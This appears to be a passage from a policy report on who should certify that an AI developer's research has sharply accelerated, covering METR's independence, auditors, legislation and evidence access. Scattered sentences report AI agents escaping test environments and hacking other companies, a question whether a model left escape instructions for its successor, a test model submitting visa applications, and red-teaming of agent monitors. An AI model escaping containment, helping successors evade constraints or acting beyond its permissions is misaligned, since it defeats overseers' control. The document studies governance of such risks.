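METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, as it announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AISI, and the EU's AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing loss of control. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, a charity-rating page, puts METR's annual revenue at $14 million, more than CAISI's budget.

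METR takes no money from AI companies and has tightened its rules on donations from their employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that METR was open to donations from these employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, in amounts it calls significant.

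*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges considers free model use worth millions of dollars a form of payment. He also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects that the foundation meant the money for METR all along, but concedes that he can't prove it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with such ties would have to withdraw from the audit.

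METR has partly answered this by publicly criticising Anthropic's risk reports both before and after Gyges wrote. Neither criticism did Anthropic much harm, though, so they don't show how METR would behave if a finding threatened a company's business. Gyges has a stronger point when he says that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has kept its power to redact even with METR's staff working inside its offices.

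### The case for private auditors

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued for private verification of AI developers in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026). He compares it to financial auditing. American law requires public companies to publish their accounts, but investors trust the figures because private auditors check them against common standards. A private body writes those standards under Securities and Exchange Commission oversight. Nobody routinely checks whether AI developers follow the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to publish.

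Ball's example is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex that month. Within 24 hours The Midas Project, an AI safety group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 and could owe millions of dollars in fines. Ball took no side, because he was advising an organisation that was writing about the law. He said that OpenAI's policy contained ambiguities and no trusted institution existed to resolve them, so people argued about them online.

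Under Ball's proposal, private bodies would verify that developers keep their own safety commitments, and would report their findings publicly and privately. They could also advise the government on what automated AI research means for jobs, competition and national security. Federal agencies would oversee the verifiers. The scheme might not need a new law, since insurers could refuse liability cover to developers that have not passed verification. He prefers private bodies because governments struggle to recruit experts and to buy technology.

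Early drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required audits, but legislators removed the requirement. Ball thinks they were probably right to do so, because the drafts did not settle who would audit, what qualifications auditors would need or how they would stay financially independent. Another Californian bill, SB 813, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. It stalled in committee in 2025.

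Ball lists ways his own proposal could fail. Verification could cost so much that new companies can't enter the market. The industry could capture its verifiers, or the verifiers could join it in lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out. Verification could also decline into box-ticking. Ball discloses his own interests in the field. He is an unpaid adviser to a research institute for AI auditing, holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, and is affiliated with Fathom, which promotes independent verification.

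Accounting shows the risk of letting certifiers do other business with the companies they assess. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. It approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. AI evaluation has no such rule. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators, and Accenture also partners with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude.

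The analogy with accountants has a larger gap. Ball's verifiers would mainly check whether a company had followed its own policy. They could confirm that the right people at Anthropic had approved the November determination without forming a view on whether progress was about to double. Accountants also have agreed rules for measuring profit, but there are none for measuring the acceleration factor, and METR's estimate of it varied widely with the method.

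### What Anthropic would require of outside assessors

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), addressed mainly to the US federal government, proposes a fuller system. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. At least every six months, these companies would have to publish a report on the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Automated research would count only in key areas where it could make the other three risks worse.

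Each company would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator that has no financial interest in the company and whose reviewers have no major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of whether the report gave adequate information, its analysis was rigorous, and its redactions were appropriate, and would state any disagreement with key claims. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information, but the company generally could not restrict it in other ways.

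Anthropic also considers that a company could shop around for the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, a government agency might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, and might have to disclose their funding, shares and past employment. Other options are a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with a developer, and a common industry fund to pay for reviews.

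An evaluator's finding could have legal force under one of Anthropic's options. An agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models if an evaluation found that a company's deployed models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards. It could do the same if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access. But the evaluator would be judging danger, so a finding like METR's in November, that the risk was low but a crossing was plausible, would not lead to penalties. Legislators who wanted evaluators to certify a threshold would also have to ask them whether it had been crossed.

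Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but it would give companies only six months after the law is enacted to start using evaluators.

### The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on

OpenAI and Microsoft included an expert panel in the agreement they announced on 28 October 2025. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 in return for rights to its technology and, later, a share of its revenue. Some of those rights would end when OpenAI reached AGI, and under the earlier terms OpenAI's board decided when it had.

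The 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI left it to OpenAI to declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. Verification would have ended the revenue-sharing arrangement, although OpenAI would have kept paying what it already owed for some time. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whatever the panel found.

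Under this arrangement, OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one, and both had the money and knowledge to challenge a weak argument. Anthropic's self-certification lacks this strength, because nobody with a comparable stake was in a position to contest its determination in November.

The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, however, so it could have prevented a false alarm but not corrected a missed crossing. The companies also did not publish how they would choose its members, what information the members could see, or what test they would apply. OpenAI's charter defines AGI so loosely that the members would have had a lot to argue about.

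In April 2026 the companies, with billions of dollars at stake, changed the terms again and in effect replaced the expert panel's judgement with a date. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, however far its technology advances. This removed the panel's main financial purpose before OpenAI had made any formal declaration for it to check. When Greg Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, far less money depended on the question than a year earlier.

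### How many people the work would take

METR's website names 27 technical and six operations staff, and Gyges gives a total of about 35. Staff at other evaluators are harder to count for this purpose. AISI is larger but publishes mostly on other risks. SecureBio, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, specialises in biology, and Apollo Research is best known for its work on deceptive behaviour in models. METR's 27 technical staff are the firmest count of people whose organisation has already measured a developer's pace of progress.

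METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or 27.5 weeks of one person's work. Reviewing five developers every quarter would take 20 such studies a year, or 550 weeks of work. That would require 12.5 people working 44 weeks a year.

| Assumption | People needed | Share of METR's 27 technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Each review takes as much work as the Anthropic study | 12.5 | 46% |
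| Two teams analyse each developer independently | 25 | 93% |
| Six people work inside each developer, as METR's do at Anthropic | 30 | 111% |

By the lowest figure, the field has enough people today if METR gives up nearly half its other technical work. That figure is probably too low for a certifier. Anthropic had invited METR and already had its own index of model capabilities, while another company might hand over records only under pressure. The study's range was also too wide to settle whether Anthropic had reached a factor of 2, and a firmer answer would take more work. Later reviews of the same company should go faster because the reviewers would know its systems, but probably not by enough to offset the extra work.

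METR could not easily drop its other work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Demand for evaluators is also growing. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

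METR has said for some time that it is short of people. Barnes called growing the team the "central constraint" on doing more research and monitoring the industry. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said its future as an auditor depended partly on whether it could hire enough talent "without detracting from our top priority of developing the science". That priority matters because if an evaluator spends all its time on reviews, its methods will eventually fall behind the models it reviews.

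Large AI developers could easily pay for independent experts. If GiveRadar's revenue figure is current, METR costs about $400,000 a year per employee. At that rate, thirty people would cost $12 million a year, or $2.4 million for each of five developers. But Barnes says fundraising limits METR's recruiting because AI companies' pay has risen so fast. According to its *Careers* page, METR offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, but a nonprofit can't match the shares those companies give their staff.

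### Why a shortage weakens independence

Most people who can judge a research automation threshold have done AI research at a leading company or could get a job at one. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, which hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI in 2025. Evaluators are just as likely to move to the companies, and this can easily overlap with a review, as with the member of the Anthropic study team who had discussed a job at Anthropic. Even without an offer, an evaluator who hopes to work at a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

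Shares create another conflict of interest. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate, but former employees, the outsiders who know a company best, often keep their shares. Former Anthropic staff will be able to sell theirs more easily once the company's shares trade publicly. Selling doesn't remove every conflict, because someone with OpenAI shares also has a financial interest in what the public believes about Anthropic.

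METR also relies on Anthropic's free models to analyse the company's data. If Anthropic withdrew them, METR would lose a research tool as well as its access. Ball expects AI to do much of the verification, which would increase this dependence. Using a competitor's model would reduce it, but developers may refuse to let their confidential data pass through a rival's systems.

Scarcity makes each of these conflicts worse. If ten organisations could do METR's work, a company that dropped a critical evaluator would probably face another critical one, and people would notice the change. When only one or two can do it, dropping the evaluator may mean that nobody outside the company judges whether the threshold has been crossed. The shortage does give METR some power over a company that wants a credible review, since the company has few alternatives, but not over one that would rather have no review.

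### What could reduce the shortage

Recusal, in which people with a conflict stand aside, is the easiest remedy, and METR already has a conflict-of-interest policy. A stricter rule than the one it applied at Anthropic would have kept the person who had discussed a job off the project. If there are several developers to review, someone with ties to one could work on another, so recusal need not waste much labour. It works less well for social ties, which may involve most of a small organisation's staff, including its managers.

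Experts could work for evaluators on paid secondments of a year or so while their usual employer keeps their job open. AI companies have the most suitable people to lend, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to show its training data to an OpenAI employee, and a secondee could not credibly judge their own employer. Universities, national laboratories and government institutes could lend people with fewer conflicts of interest but less experience of how the largest models are built.

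A common fund would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator by cutting its fee. Companies could also contribute use of their models, so that an evaluator would not depend on the company under review for its tools. If contributions were voluntary, the largest companies could still threaten to leave together, so a compulsory levy would be safer. A fund would not by itself increase the number of experts, and an evaluator that accepted industry money could not say, as METR can, that it takes none.

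Making evaluators wait before they can join a developer makes the job less attractive to the people it needs, since many would be giving up years of much higher pay. A long waiting period could leave evaluators more independent but fewer in number. A shortage would also limit Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators at random, which does little good until several are qualified.

Training more people would directly address the shortage. Much of METR's study consisted of interviews, statistical analysis and checks on records of staff and computing power, which economists, statisticians and accountants could learn to do. METR has also helped write AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, which new organisations could follow. It is harder to teach someone to judge whether a benchmark still measures research ability, or whether a company's staff have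 correctly interpreted an internal result. People mostly learn this by doing AI research, so a training programme that began now would produce few such judges within a year.

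## Should elected officials make the declaration?

Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, METR's staff or the head of a government institute. This matters little while a determination only requires a company to keep better logs and publish more reports, but it matters more if a declaration allows a government to halt training runs, redirect researchers and chips, or take emergency powers. Some people would lose their jobs or savings under such measures in order to protect others. The democratic argument is that someone answerable to voters should take responsibility for that choice.

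One compromise would have experts declare that the threshold has been crossed and politicians decide how to respond, but it works only if the declaration doesn't trigger the response automatically. If a law imposes restrictions as soon as a crossing is declared, the experts who declare it are in effect also imposing the restrictions.

The finding itself also involves a value judgment. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration factor ran from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. To turn that range into a yes or no, a certifier has to compare the harm of a false alarm, which could hold back useful products, with the harm of a missed crossing, which could leave a government unprepared. AI researchers have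 no special knowledge of how to weigh those harms. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued similarly that experts understand the weapons better than other citizens do but are no better at judging which risks a society should run.

### What AI company employees asked for

Some of the people with the best view of the evidence want governments to be more involved. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Clark reproduces it in full in *Import AI 467*. The signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

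They warned that AI capabilities might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

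The statement is good evidence that insiders doubt their companies can manage the problem alone. It is weaker evidence that politicians should certify a crossing, because the signatories asked for tools but did not say who should decide when to use them. They also did not ask for an immediate pause. The request was partly in the companies' own interest, because a company that wants to slow down without losing ground gains if the government makes its rivals slow down too.

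### How politicians might get it wrong

Critics of the democratic argument say that politicians lack the expertise to judge a threshold. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding that kind of expertise. Politicians can act on analysis they couldn't do themselves, as health ministers and presidents routinely do, but they need staff who can tell good advice from bad. For instance, someone would have had to explain why METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration factor was 1.9 on the company's own trend but 1.4 with other developers' models included.

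Elected officials also depend on campaign money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the funders of Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger rules. Politicians who judged these companies would be judging organisations that, directly or through their executives, had helped fund campaigns to elect or defeat them.

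An official may also act too early, or without a clear reason. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), the department cited undefined national security concerns. Mike Masnick, who writes the blog Techdirt and is a critic of the order, reports that Anthropic shut off access to both models. He says a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, triggered the order, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government.

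The order shows that an administration can move within days of a model's release, faster than any outside evaluator has assessed a company's pace of research. But without a published definition, outsiders could not check whether the models qualified. Amazon also sells its own AI models, so officials who rely on such tips need independent evidence.

Another problem is that an elected official's statements about AI risk can vary within weeks, as President Trump's did in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he set up a task force on AI. Reuters reported in early November that he said he didn't "mind guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we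 oppose any form of robust regulation".

Over the same weeks, Anthropic's published estimate of its acceleration rose from at least 1.5 to 1.9. Trump may have opposed strict rules throughout and changed only his tone. Even so, his recent speeches would have been a better guide than the technical evidence to whether he would declare that the threshold had been crossed.

Elections add to the difficulty. Americans voted on 3 November, METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met its threshold. If an elected official had been the certifier, declaring in October would have looked like an attempt to frighten voters, and waiting until after the vote would have looked like an attempt to reassure them.

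Politicians may also never decide. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. The same week, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, announced a similar appeal from members of both parties.

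A legislature that puts off a decision may later rush into a bad one. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* warns that a political backlash against AI could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would slow AI companies whether or not any had crossed a threshold.

### How the WHO separated advice from decision

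The World Health Organization (WHO) has experts advise and one official decide. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, its Director-General determines whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". He must first consult an emergency committee of outside experts. He doesn't have to follow its advice, but he must tell governments what the committee thought.

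In June 2022, when countries had reported about 3,000 cases in an mpox outbreak, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted its advice. By the next meeting, on 21 July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories. Nine members still opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros declared the emergency two days later.

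The members largely agreed about the number of cases and how the virus was spreading. Those against a declaration pointed out that a dozen countries had most of the cases and that few patients became severely ill. They also worried that a declaration would increase stigma against gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the patients. Those in favour expected the disease to spread further and believed there was a duty to use every available means against it. So part of the disagreement was about what a declaration would do, and that is the kind of question a responsible official has the strongest claim to decide.

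If the majority's advice had been binding, the WHO would not have declared an emergency in July. Countries eventually reported more than 87,000 cases, which suggests that Tedros was right to treat the outbreak as serious. But new cases began to fall within weeks of the declaration, partly because people at risk changed their behaviour and got vaccinated, and nobody can say how much the declaration contributed to the fall.

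Under a similar rule for research automation, technical advisers would publish their vote and their reasons, and an official would make the declaration and explain any departure from the advice. The official could act before the experts agreed, which is useful when the evidence has several plausible interpretations. The official could also ignore advisers who were nearly unanimous that a company had crossed the line, though publishing the advice would make that embarrassing.

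The example supports separating the two jobs better than it supports giving the decision to elected politicians. Governments had re-elected Tedros as Director-General two months earlier for his second and last term, so he faced no further election. The stakes of a declaration were also fairly low, because it led to recommendations that countries could ignore. An official whose declaration would halt a company's training runs during an election campaign would face much more pressure.

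### The Super Intelligence Force

The American body closest to an official certifier under the president's control is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, among its members. The task force will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

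Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. If Anthropic's acceleration factor is 1.9, the company will make as much progress in those 120 days as it would have made in 228 days at its earlier pace.

The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Research automation isn't listed, though it could fall under the last topic. According to the White House, no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

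Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the leaders, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. The first case they took up involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A company can report incidents like these on the day they happen, but a gradual rise in the speed of research would not trigger a report unless someone defined the point at which it became reportable.

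The task force has some advantages as a certifier. Its members run agencies with classified information about foreign developers, and President Trump answers to voters for what they do. But the task force has published no threshold or standard of evidence, and Trump can overrule it.

One of its leaders also runs an agency that is investigating a company it would have to judge. On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic's executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A company under investigation has good reason to disclose no more than the law requires, and its lawyers might advise against admitting that it could be near a threshold.

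### Defining, delegating or voting

A legislature can define a threshold in law and leave others to apply it, or it can also name the agency that decides whether the threshold has been crossed. A third option is for legislators to vote on that question themselves. Several recent American bills would assign parts of this work.

| Bill | Sponsors | What officials would do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department would test the most powerful models before sale |
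| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | The Homeland Security Department could order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, August 2026 | Representative George Whitesides (Democrat) | The director of NIST would assess trends in AI systems' ability to do AI research |

The clear advantage of a legal definition over a company's policy is that the company can't rewrite it. Anthropic changed its own threshold in April 2026 and again in July. But Congress would struggle to correct a flawed definition that quickly, and it tends to choose measures that are easy to check. Hawley and Blumenthal would make testing compulsory for developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier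 AI*. Computing power is easier to count than an acceleration factor, but it is a poor measure of who or what is doing a company's research. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to a legal threshold for research automation, but it leaves developers to judge their own models first.

Lieu and Moran's bill would delegate a different finding. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Homeland Security could act against models the government considers too dangerous. The department would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment.

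Officials could use such a power after the threshold is crossed, but they would have to show that a model could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's November determination would not have been enough, because it concerned the company's pace and the models it expected to build.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would bar NIST from signing an agreement to test a frontier model before release unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to build that model. NIST could ask for figures the company already keeps, an estimate of how much work AI did without human review, and the method used to make that estimate. The tests would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research on its own. The Office of Rep. Whitesides calls the bill a response to the employees' July statement.

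The bill would give the government evidence about causes, which tests alone can't supply. If NIST collected the same figures for several models in a row, it could see whether AI's share of the work was growing along with the pace of progress. But the bill sets no threshold and requires no official to declare anything. It also relies on voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked the new condition could refuse to sign, and the government would lose the tests as well as the figures.

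None of the three bills has become law. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A congressional vote on the finding itself would have the most democratic legitimacy, but it would be hard to use. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president. A vote that imposed duties on a company would therefore need the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A resolution passed without the president would only be a statement of opinion.

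The president's veto makes it hard for Congress to end a national emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end the one Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. The emergency lasted until he left office in 2021. If Congress let the president declare a research automation emergency on similar terms, it would struggle to correct a false alarm. If Congress kept the power to declare one for itself, the president could veto its declaration.

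### The proposal to subpoena Anthropic

Congress can help establish whether a company has crossed a threshold without making the finding itself, because its committees can compel people to testify and hand over documents. The majority party controls this power, and in 2026 the members most interested in using it on AI companies were in the minority.

*House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August asking the two companies how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. House Democrats also wanted the companies' chief executives to testify under oath, which only Speaker Johnson, a Republican, could arrange. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one question to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help the next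 model escape its constraints. A company could ignore such letters without breaking the law.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections and take control on 3 January 2027. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument, has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea on 9 November, the day before Anthropic's determination. He wants Congress to see METR's assessment, including the parts Anthropic redacted, and everything else the company and its chief executive know about the acceleration.

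The main weakness of METR's work at Anthropic was that the company chose what outsiders could read. A subpoena would avoid that problem, and it could also reach developers that have never invited an evaluator in. If a company refused, a committee could hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute, and a civil lawsuit could take years. Evidence about the pace of research goes out of date within months, so a company may benefit from the delay even if it eventually loses.

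The proposal could also do harm. Anthropic voluntarily let METR see its data. If Congress then seized the results, other companies might refuse such studies or write down less about how fast they are moving. Mowshowitz himself would accept redactions if they were necessary to get a report at all. Congress could reduce this risk by demanding the same records from every large developer, so that a company would gain nothing by keeping evaluators out.

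Members would also need people who could interpret the records. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how to set AI rules quickly in the new Congress. A select committee is a temporary body that a chamber sets up for one subject. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for one with members from both houses to deal with automated AI research. Such a committee could hire specialists and keep them working on the subject for a whole term.

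The declaration would have to compete for the attention of members of Congress. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts the inquiries that lawmakers have promised into ten categories, including chips, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's companies.

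## What must a certifier see, and what if the evidence is secret?

Congress could subpoena a developer's records, but like any other certifier, it would first need to know which records to ask for. Its finding may be wrong if the developer withholds evidence. If a certifier sees the evidence but can't publish it, nobody else can check whether the finding is right.

### The evidence and who holds it

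Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold raises questions about the pace of progress, its cause and its likely direction, and no single record answers them all.

| Evidence | What it helps to settle | What METR got at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Whether a model can do researchers' work | No hands-on access |
| Benchmark scores of every model, with dates | Whether progress has sped up | Scores for released and unreleased models |
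| Training compute, by use | Whether more chips explain the speed-up | Compute for each kind of training, but no check of the split between capabilities and safety |
| Staff numbers | Whether hiring explains the speed-up | Headcount data |
| Records of AI use | How much of the work AI does | Usage data and analyses of how much AI speeds up staff |
| Interviews and surveys | How the work has changed, and why | About fifteen interviews, plus survey results |
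| Forecasts for future models | Whether to expect a doubling | Forecasts for a future model, which METR couldn't publish |

The developer has all of this evidence, most of which no one else has. Cloud providers and chip makers know roughly how many chips a developer has, but not how it divides them among training, experiments and customers. Outsiders can estimate staff numbers from company filings and professional networking sites, but they can't work out the scores of a model they have never seen.

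Interviews matter because the numbers alone don't show what caused the speed-up. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. A certifier could check the hiring explanation against headcount records. If the research staff grew no faster after October 2025 than before, hiring would be unlikely to explain the change of pace.

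### What released models leave out

An outsider who tests only released models is judging the company by its older systems. Some models, like Anthropic's Model 2, are never released, and staff use others for research for months before customers can use them.

Release dates can also distort the measured pace. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, and each one scores 10 points higher than the last. If the company always waits two months before release, outsiders see the right pace two months late. If the wait grows by a month each time, releases come five months apart, and progress looks 20 per cent slower than it is. A shrinking wait would make progress look faster than it is. METR could avoid the problem for unreleased models by using the day most Anthropic employees got access to them.

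On 30 November, Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models. If its research continues during the pause, anyone who tracks its releases will see no progress.

Companies may also get more out of the same model than their customers do. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies run their own models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. The figure is a loose guess, but companies plausibly do use more. An agent that can run thousands of experiments at once will contribute more to research than one answering a single customer, even if both score the same on a benchmark.

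METR has argued that testing a model just before release is also too late for safety. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, staff could misuse it, or it could sabotage research inside the company. METR recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely, at the latest. A certifier of research automation would want evidence at the same point, because that is when the model starts to affect the pace of research.

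### Levels of access

| Access | What the certifier can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Test released models as customers get them | METR's November evaluation of public models |
| Early or special versions | Test models before release or with some safeguards off | CAISI and AISI |
| Unredacted documents | Check the developer's argument against more of its evidence | METR's review of the February risk report |
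| Internal data and interviews | Measure the pace of progress and look for causes | METR's study from August to October |
| Employee-like access | Work inside the company with its own tools | Six METR staff at Anthropic since October |

Early access might be enough to certify a threshold about one model, such as Google DeepMind's automation level, but a threshold about a company's pace requires at least internal data.

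Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic gave the six METR employees company equipment and workspace. This arrangement keeps confidential data inside the company, but it could also let Anthropic see what the evaluators are looking at.

Data that leaves the company creates a security risk, and an evaluator that held the secrets of five competing developers would be a more attractive target than any one of them. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.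 METR (2026) explained in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

### The terms of METR's work at Anthropic

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, though according to Brinsa it gave METR more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores Anthropic had produced. A certifier could reproduce a few of a developer's internal scores, chosen at random, as CAISI did with two of the published scores for GLM-5.2.

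Anthropic could redact METR's text, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed. METR could also freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. It then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe most of the evidence it had found most informative, and the evidence it had to leave out covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also gave no figures for the acceleration at individual stages of training, or for AI's share of it. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

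These terms differ from those of METR's earlier reviews. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the redactions were in Anthropic's report, and METR saw the full text and gave its view on each of five labelled passages. For the February report on automated research, METR noted that Anthropic had requested no specific redactions, but that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company can therefore withhold a great deal without redacting anything, so a right to disclose redactions is useful only if it also covers evidence that was never in the draft.

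### Is Anthropic's reason a good one?

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on similar grounds. McCandlish admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

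The case for secrecy is strongest for estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, since a rival could use them to decide which research to pursue. Safety is another reason for secrecy, because publishing evidence that sped up every developer would worsen the problem the threshold is meant to warn about.

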